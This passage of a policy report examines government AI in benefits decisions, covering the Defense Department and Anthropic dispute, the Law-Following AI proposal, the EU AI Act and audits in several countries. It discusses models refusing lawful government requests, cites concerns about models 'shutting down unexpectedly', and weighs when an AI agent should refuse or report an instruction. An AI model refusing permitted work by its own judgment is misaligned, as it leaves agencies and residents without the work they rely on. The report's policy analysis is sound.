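The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether private parties doing state-funded work are state actors. In West v. Atkins (1988), it treated a private doctor as a state actor because the state had hired him to care for its prisoners. But in Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), it held that private nursing homes were not state actors when they decided to move Medicaid patients to a lower level of care, even though the state paid most of the bills and adjusted benefits afterwards. The home-care vendor can argue that it has even less power than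 those homes, since an official signs every decision.

The proposal is most convincing when a vendor runs the model in each case and the agency adopts the resulting number almost automatically. It is much less convincing for a company that sold a general-purpose language model without knowing that anyone would use it for home care. Liability also complicates state control, because a company that has to pay for harm will want more say over how the agency uses its product.

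### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic fought over who decides how the AI used by the military may behave. A state could face the same question about its own AI.

The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

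Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another vendor.

The Department held that a company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed less about these uses than about who could rule them out. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Department to call it in real time to request exceptions.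 If so, officials could have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation.

Anthropic refused the Department's final demand on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and Treasury staff lost access within a week, while the Defense Department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Agencies evidently need an exit plan even when the vendor is willing to keep serving them.

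### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In one case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The company also could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. To update Claude, it had to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers tested before approving it. Many state agencies would welcome such an arrangement.

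Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in question concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. She also stressed that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority did not require a bad motive. It responded to Anthropic's lack of an off switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI systems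 "that remain trapped in amber".

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a company that openly enforces its contract.

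Lin's findings and the majority's reply about training are compatible, because a customer can control a fixed version of a model while the vendor decides what the next version will be like. The vendor's power matters more the sooner the customer needs a new version. The home-care agency could keep a good scoring model until the law changes, but a military that needs the best available language model may want a replacement within months. Every company that trains such models has this power, but the majority singled out Anthropic because it refused a contract term that the Department considered essential.

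Commentators also disagree about how much control a government should let a vendor keep. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

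The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

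### "Any lawful use" as a contract term

In January 2026, before the dispute became public, Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many civilian agencies, proposed a similar term, under which vendors would license their AI for any lawful government purpose.

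A state could copy this clause to remove the vendor's written limits on use, but the clause would not by itself give the agency a fixed version of the software, the logs or a way to leave the vendor. A model can also still refuse a task because of its training.

The clause could also remove a protection that residents would want to keep. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about essential government services without human review. If state law allowed full automation, this policy would protect the home-care resident better than the law would. But OpenAI can change its policy at any time, and voters cannot remove its managers. A legislature that wants human review should require it by statute, so that the requirement binds the agency whichever product it buys.

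### Should government AI refuse illegal orders?

State control can itself endanger citizens. Suppose a governor wants to punish a county that voted against her by cutting home care there. She would once have needed dozens of nurses to falsify their assessments, and some would have refused or called a reporter. If the agency fully controls a model that does the assessments, one loyal official can add a penalty for that county's postcodes in an afternoon.

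O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter address this danger in *Law-Following AI* (2025), focusing on AI agents that can do the work of skilled staff. They warn against "AI henchmen" that would carry out any instruction, legal or not. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, much as a soldier must refuse a plainly illegal order.

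Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. An AI agent that handles home-care cases could recognize that a postcode penalty has no basis in the statute, refuse to apply it and report the instruction.

One difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the law means. Officials and courts often disagree in good faith, and models make legal mistakes, as Nevada's appeals tool did when it cited an incorrect Nevada law. A model that refused every doubtful instruction would in effect overrule the agency's lawyers. It would be safer for the model to refuse only clearly illegal instructions, send doubtful ones to a lawyer, and follow the lawyer's written answer. The postcode penalty is clear enough to refuse, but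 a dispute over what counts as "appropriate" help would go to the lawyer.

The appeals court's worry about models that stop unexpectedly applies here too, because a mistaken refusal can delay a resident's care. But officials can still act after a refusal by having the task done by hand, and a named person then has to take responsibility. An agency that has rehearsed manual work can tolerate a few mistaken refusals. A military operation may not leave time for manual work, which is a reason to settle the limits well before anyone relies on the model.

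Obeying the law is also a weak safeguard where the law is out of date. Amodei objected to domestic surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. A law-following model would carry out surveillance that is harmful but still legal, just as an "any lawful use" clause would allow it. Vendors' own limits can cover such gaps for a while, but they let a company decide what is allowed. Only legislatures can close the gaps in a way that voters control.

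Self-hosting also weakens any limit built into the model, because an agency that holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The state therefore needs to divide control among its own officials as well as take it back from vendors. One official could propose a change to the home-care model, another would have to approve it, and the system would send a record of it to someone outside the agency whom the governor cannot dismiss. Imposing the postcode penalty would then require several people's cooperation again, as it did when nurses set the hours.

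## Who checks the evidence, and what have the checks found?

Even if the home-care agency passes every test described so far, the public may still have only the agency's word for the results. Someone outside the agency needs to be able to check whether it ran the tests and whether it left out any that went badly.

| Kind of check | Who carries it out | What it could reveal about the home-care model | What it could miss |
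|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The agency | That the model exists and who sold it | Whether anything the agency claims about it is true |
| Impact assessment | The agency, usually before launch | Whom a wrong cut would harm, and which safeguards the agency plans | Whether the safeguards work |
| Conformity assessment | The vendor or an outside body | Whether the model meets a list of legal requirements | How officials use the model |
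| Outside audit | A firm or university that the agency hires | How the model and its reviewers do on real files | Anything the contract excludes |
| Court of audit | A public auditor independent of the government | The same, with legal power to demand records | Most systems, because it can open only a few each year |

A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a system meets stated requirements. State auditors and comptrollers are the American counterparts of courts of audit.

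Agencies and vendors mostly carry out the first three checks on themselves. This costs little and means the checkers know the software, but it also lets agencies and vendors decide what counts as a problem. A hired auditor is more independent, although the agency chooses the auditor, writes the questions and can often keep the report private.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of an agency

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines several of these checks and applies to state agencies as well as companies. Under the Act, whoever develops a system is the "provider" and whoever uses it is the "deployer". The home-care vendor would be the provider and the agency the deployer. An agency that built its own model would be both.

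The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it clearly covers the home-care model. It also covers many uses in policing, border control, courts, schools and hiring.

A provider is exempt from these duties if its system only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming mail, and does not profile people. The home-care model evaluates a resident's health to set her hours, so it probably does profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, shortens the public registration form for exempted systems. Providers still have to document their reasoning, and national authorities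 can ask to see it.

Under Article 13, the vendor must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system can't explain its output may have little to disclose about this.

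Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, so a vendor could argue that a stop button and a warning about automation bias are enough, even if the official in the seeded-error test missed 22 of 40 errors.

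Articles 26 and 27 set out the agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell residents that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short for a resident whose appeal takes a year.

Before first use, a public agency must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment describes who could be harmed and how, how human oversight will work, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency sends the results to the national authority that enforces the act, and the public can read a summary in an EU database. Under the 2026 amendments, the agency may reuse parts of its data protection assessment. Because the rights assessment is made before launch, it can only predict how well officials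 will catch errors.

### Who assesses the model?

Under Article 43, the provider of a benefits model does its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the act's requirements, confirms that it developed the model as documented, and then signs a declaration. According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, outside assessment bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

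This arrangement has some merit, because the vendor knows the model best and outside assessors with the right skills are scarce. A vendor that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation through the national enforcement authority. But each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so the agency may face less risk of a fine than the vendor.

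The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The French rule is stricter: an agency must validate each change before it may rely on such software alone to make decisions.

Article 86 gives the resident a right to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on a high-risk system and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the agency must provide the explanation, not the vendor, and that the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. An official's signature therefore doesn't remove the right,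 though it might remove the similar right in data protection law. The explanation has to be "clear and meaningful", but the act contains no method for testing whether it is true.

### Dates and missing standards

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

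| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Article 86, at least on paper |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 for new Annex III systems |
| August 2, 2030 | The act's requirements for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using before December 2027 |

The amendments did not change Article 86, so it took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. The home-care agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The resident could reply that Annex III already lists benefits decisions and that the legislators chose not to postpone her right. A court will probably have to decide whether she can use Article 86 before December 2027.

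An older system comes under the act before 2030 only if its design changes significantly. If the home-care agency launched its model in November 2027 and didn't change it, the model could make about 107,000 decisions before the final deadline. The rule also gives the agency a reason not to improve the model, because correcting the weight for diabetes might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once.

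Standards matter because the act's wording is general. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a vendor who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

The standard most relevant here began as a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still describes it that way. The European standards bodies have since split it into three:

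- iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the part on logging as unpublished.

- Transparency has its own draft, described in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

- The draft on human oversight came out in August 2026, and the public could comment until October 7, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

A vendor therefore cannot yet rely on a finished standard for any of the three. A standard on quality management is further along, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the vote to approve it closed in June. But that standard covers how a company organizes its work, so a company could meet it and still sell a model whose explanations are false.

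To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public consultation goes well. The committee would then address the comments in the next version. In September, a psychologist pointed out that the draft on human oversight lacks a test of reviewers. If that draft skips the vote, the first version might be published without such a test.

### How California counted zero

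In January 2025, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported to the legislature that state agencies used no high-risk automated systems. The department emailed instructions to 204 agencies, with the legal definition on the form, and 198 replied. Each agency's technology chief decided whether any of its systems fit the definition. The department sent weekly reminders to agencies that had not answered, but its report describes no attempt to check the answers.

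The corrections department and the employment department both replied. The first was using COMPAS, and the second had used a fraud detector that paused benefits for 600,000 people around Christmas 2020, according to KQED's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* (2026). The 97% response rate therefore did not show whether the answers were right.

The definition gave agencies some room to answer no. It covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect. A counselor who can override COMPAS might sincerely believe she makes the decision herself, although "assist" covers her case.

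For the second inventory, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported a high-risk system. The final list had six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued, spread across four agencies. The interviews led six other agencies to withdraw systems they had first reported. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable, since they included a cybersecurity tool and a traffic research program. But the department does not describe interviewing agencies that reported no systems, and those were the agencies whose systems the first inventory missed.

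The new inventory describes safeguards for the systems in use but gives no error rate for any system. The employment department tracks false positives in its fraud detector but does not publish the number. The cannabis regulator compared its image tool with staff inspectors on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results". California State University acknowledges outside studies in which Turnitin's AI-writing detector wrongly flagged students, especially non-native English writers, but reports no figure for its own students.

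The law also leaves out the courts and the University of California. KQED notes that the inventory omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that drafts documents and researches policy. Poppy may not meet the definition, but an employee could use it to draft a refusal of benefits.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined government algorithms more thoroughly than most public auditors have. In 2021 it published a set of requirements covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It then applied them to nine systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes are likely to happen.

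The auditors chose the nine systems, so six failures out of nine is not the failure rate for the whole government. Still, the agencies knew about these systems and were using them, and outsiders with access to the records had to establish what was missing.

The court's next review, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered far more systems in less depth. Its auditors surveyed 70 organizations and counted 433 AI systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and they did not know whether 35% met expectations. Only 5% of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register. As in California, the organizations supplied these answers themselves, but the Dutch auditors also asked them what they did not know.

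### Britain's register

Britain has had a public register of government algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021. Departments describe each tool, its purpose and the role of human staff. Registration was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would be compulsory for central departments.

By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* had already reported more than 50 automated tools, which the legal charity found largely through freedom-of-information requests. The two lists use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that departments hid tools, but the government's register should contain at least as many systems as a small charity can find.

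Public Law Project attributes part of the problem to the lack of a statutory duty to report. It also wants each decision letter to mention the tool, explain how it contributed and link to the register. Such letters would suit home care well, because a resident whose hours are cut will read the letter but is unlikely to search a national register for a model she has never heard of.

A register can also omit the most important result. Britain's welfare department tested a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, when the Guardian reported on documents obtained by the charity Public Law Project. The test was useful, and the department argued that staff still made the final decisions, but without the charity's request, a claimant's lawyer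 could not have known about the differences.

### Canada's impact assessments

A Canadian federal directive has required impact assessments for automated administrative decisions since 2020. It doesn't bind the provinces, but they could copy it. An agency answers a long questionnaire about the system and its safeguards, and the answers produce a score from 0% to 100% that places the system at one of four levels. The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

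The scoring is easy to follow, which also makes it easy to see where an agency could influence it. If the agency's safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire lowers the risk score:

final score = 0.85 × raw score

Suppose the home-care model has a raw score of 58%, which is Level III. If the agency reports enough safeguards, the score falls to 49%, which is Level II, and an official no longer has to make the final decision. The people who want to automate the decision also answer the questions about safeguards. But the directive requires outside experts to review systems at Level II and above, which should catch the more optimistic answers.

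Canada publishes the completed assessments, so a resident's lawyer can read an agency's reasoning in detail, but there have been few of them. In April 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden released a database of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when the federal government had published only about 20 assessments. The federal government's AI register, launched in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems. Many of those don't make or support administrative decisions and so need no assessment, and the directive originally exempted systems from before April 2020. An outsider can't easily tell which of the remaining systems should have had one.

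### Do independent audits do better?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, but the researchers could not tell who was breaking the law because it let each employer decide whether its software was covered.

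The city agency responsible for enforcement later reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, the comptroller reported in December 2025. Requiring an auditor is evidently not enough if nobody competent checks whether the audits take place.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a California law, signed in September, that requires companies running companion chatbots to undergo independent audits of child safety. The law does not cover benefits models, so it does not help the home-care resident. It could serve as a template for a law requiring audits of software used to cut people's care.

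The Dutch approach, in which the state auditor inspects a few high-stakes systems each year, is probably the most promising check for a state with little money. An agency that doesn't know whether its system will be next has a reason to keep its records in order. The auditor would need legal access to the vendor's servers and staff who can run a model.

### An evidence file for the home-care system

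An agency can make any of these checks much easier by keeping its evidence in one place. The following file, an invented example, covers one version of the home-care model and uses the tests from earlier sections.

| Claim | Test and result | Who ran it | Date | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can reproduce its decisions | 300 random cases rerun; all gave the original hours | State auditor | October 5, 2026 | A new model version or missing records |
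| Letters give the real reasons | Named and unnamed factors changed in 300 cases; no false letter found | University team | October 14, 2026 | A new model version or letter template |
| The reasons are lawful | Every ground used in letters compared with the statute; two removed | Agency lawyers | September 2, 2026 | A change in the law or a contrary court ruling |
| Officials can change a result | 30 corrections; all reached the letter, schedule and payment record within a working day | Internal auditors | September 15, 2026 | A change to any connected system |
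| Officials can stop the system | Unannounced drill; the last letter left 11 minutes after the order | Internal auditors | November 4, 2026 | A new host, or six months without a drill |
| Staff can work without the model | One day by hand; nobody's care would lapse in a 20-day outage | Agency managers, with the state auditor watching | November 5, 2026 | Fewer trained staff or more urgent cases |
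| Only the approved version runs | Digital fingerprint compared every morning; no mismatch | Agency IT staff | Daily | Any mismatch |
| Reviewers catch the software's errors | **Not shown:** 18 of 40 planted errors caught | Outside psychologists | September 2026 | A new test after changes to staffing or workload would replace this result |

The failed test belongs in the file. Otherwise, the agency could tell a judge that an official reviews every decision, and the judge would have no reason to suspect that she misses more than half of the errors. Once the test is on record, the agency has to give reviewers more time or stop presenting their review as a safeguard.

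Each result should come with the records behind it, including the forms, outputs and letters, with names removed for outside readers. The state auditor can then check the university team's work without repeating it all. If the team had misreported one result in ten, rerunning 30 of the 300 cases would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one false result. If it had misreported only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 27%. The auditor should choose the 30 cases after the team has handed in its results. She should also draw some new cases from the agency's full list of decisions, in case someone chose easy ones for the original 300.

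The last column matters most when the vendor updates the model. The morning fingerprint check would reveal an unapproved version, and the agency could no longer rely on the first two results for decisions made by that version. The test of corrections might still be valid, since officials enter corrections in other systems. The agency would have to return to the approved version or set the hours by hand until it had tested the new one.

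The agency should also keep each old file available, along with a working copy of the matching version of the model, until nobody can appeal any of that version's decisions.
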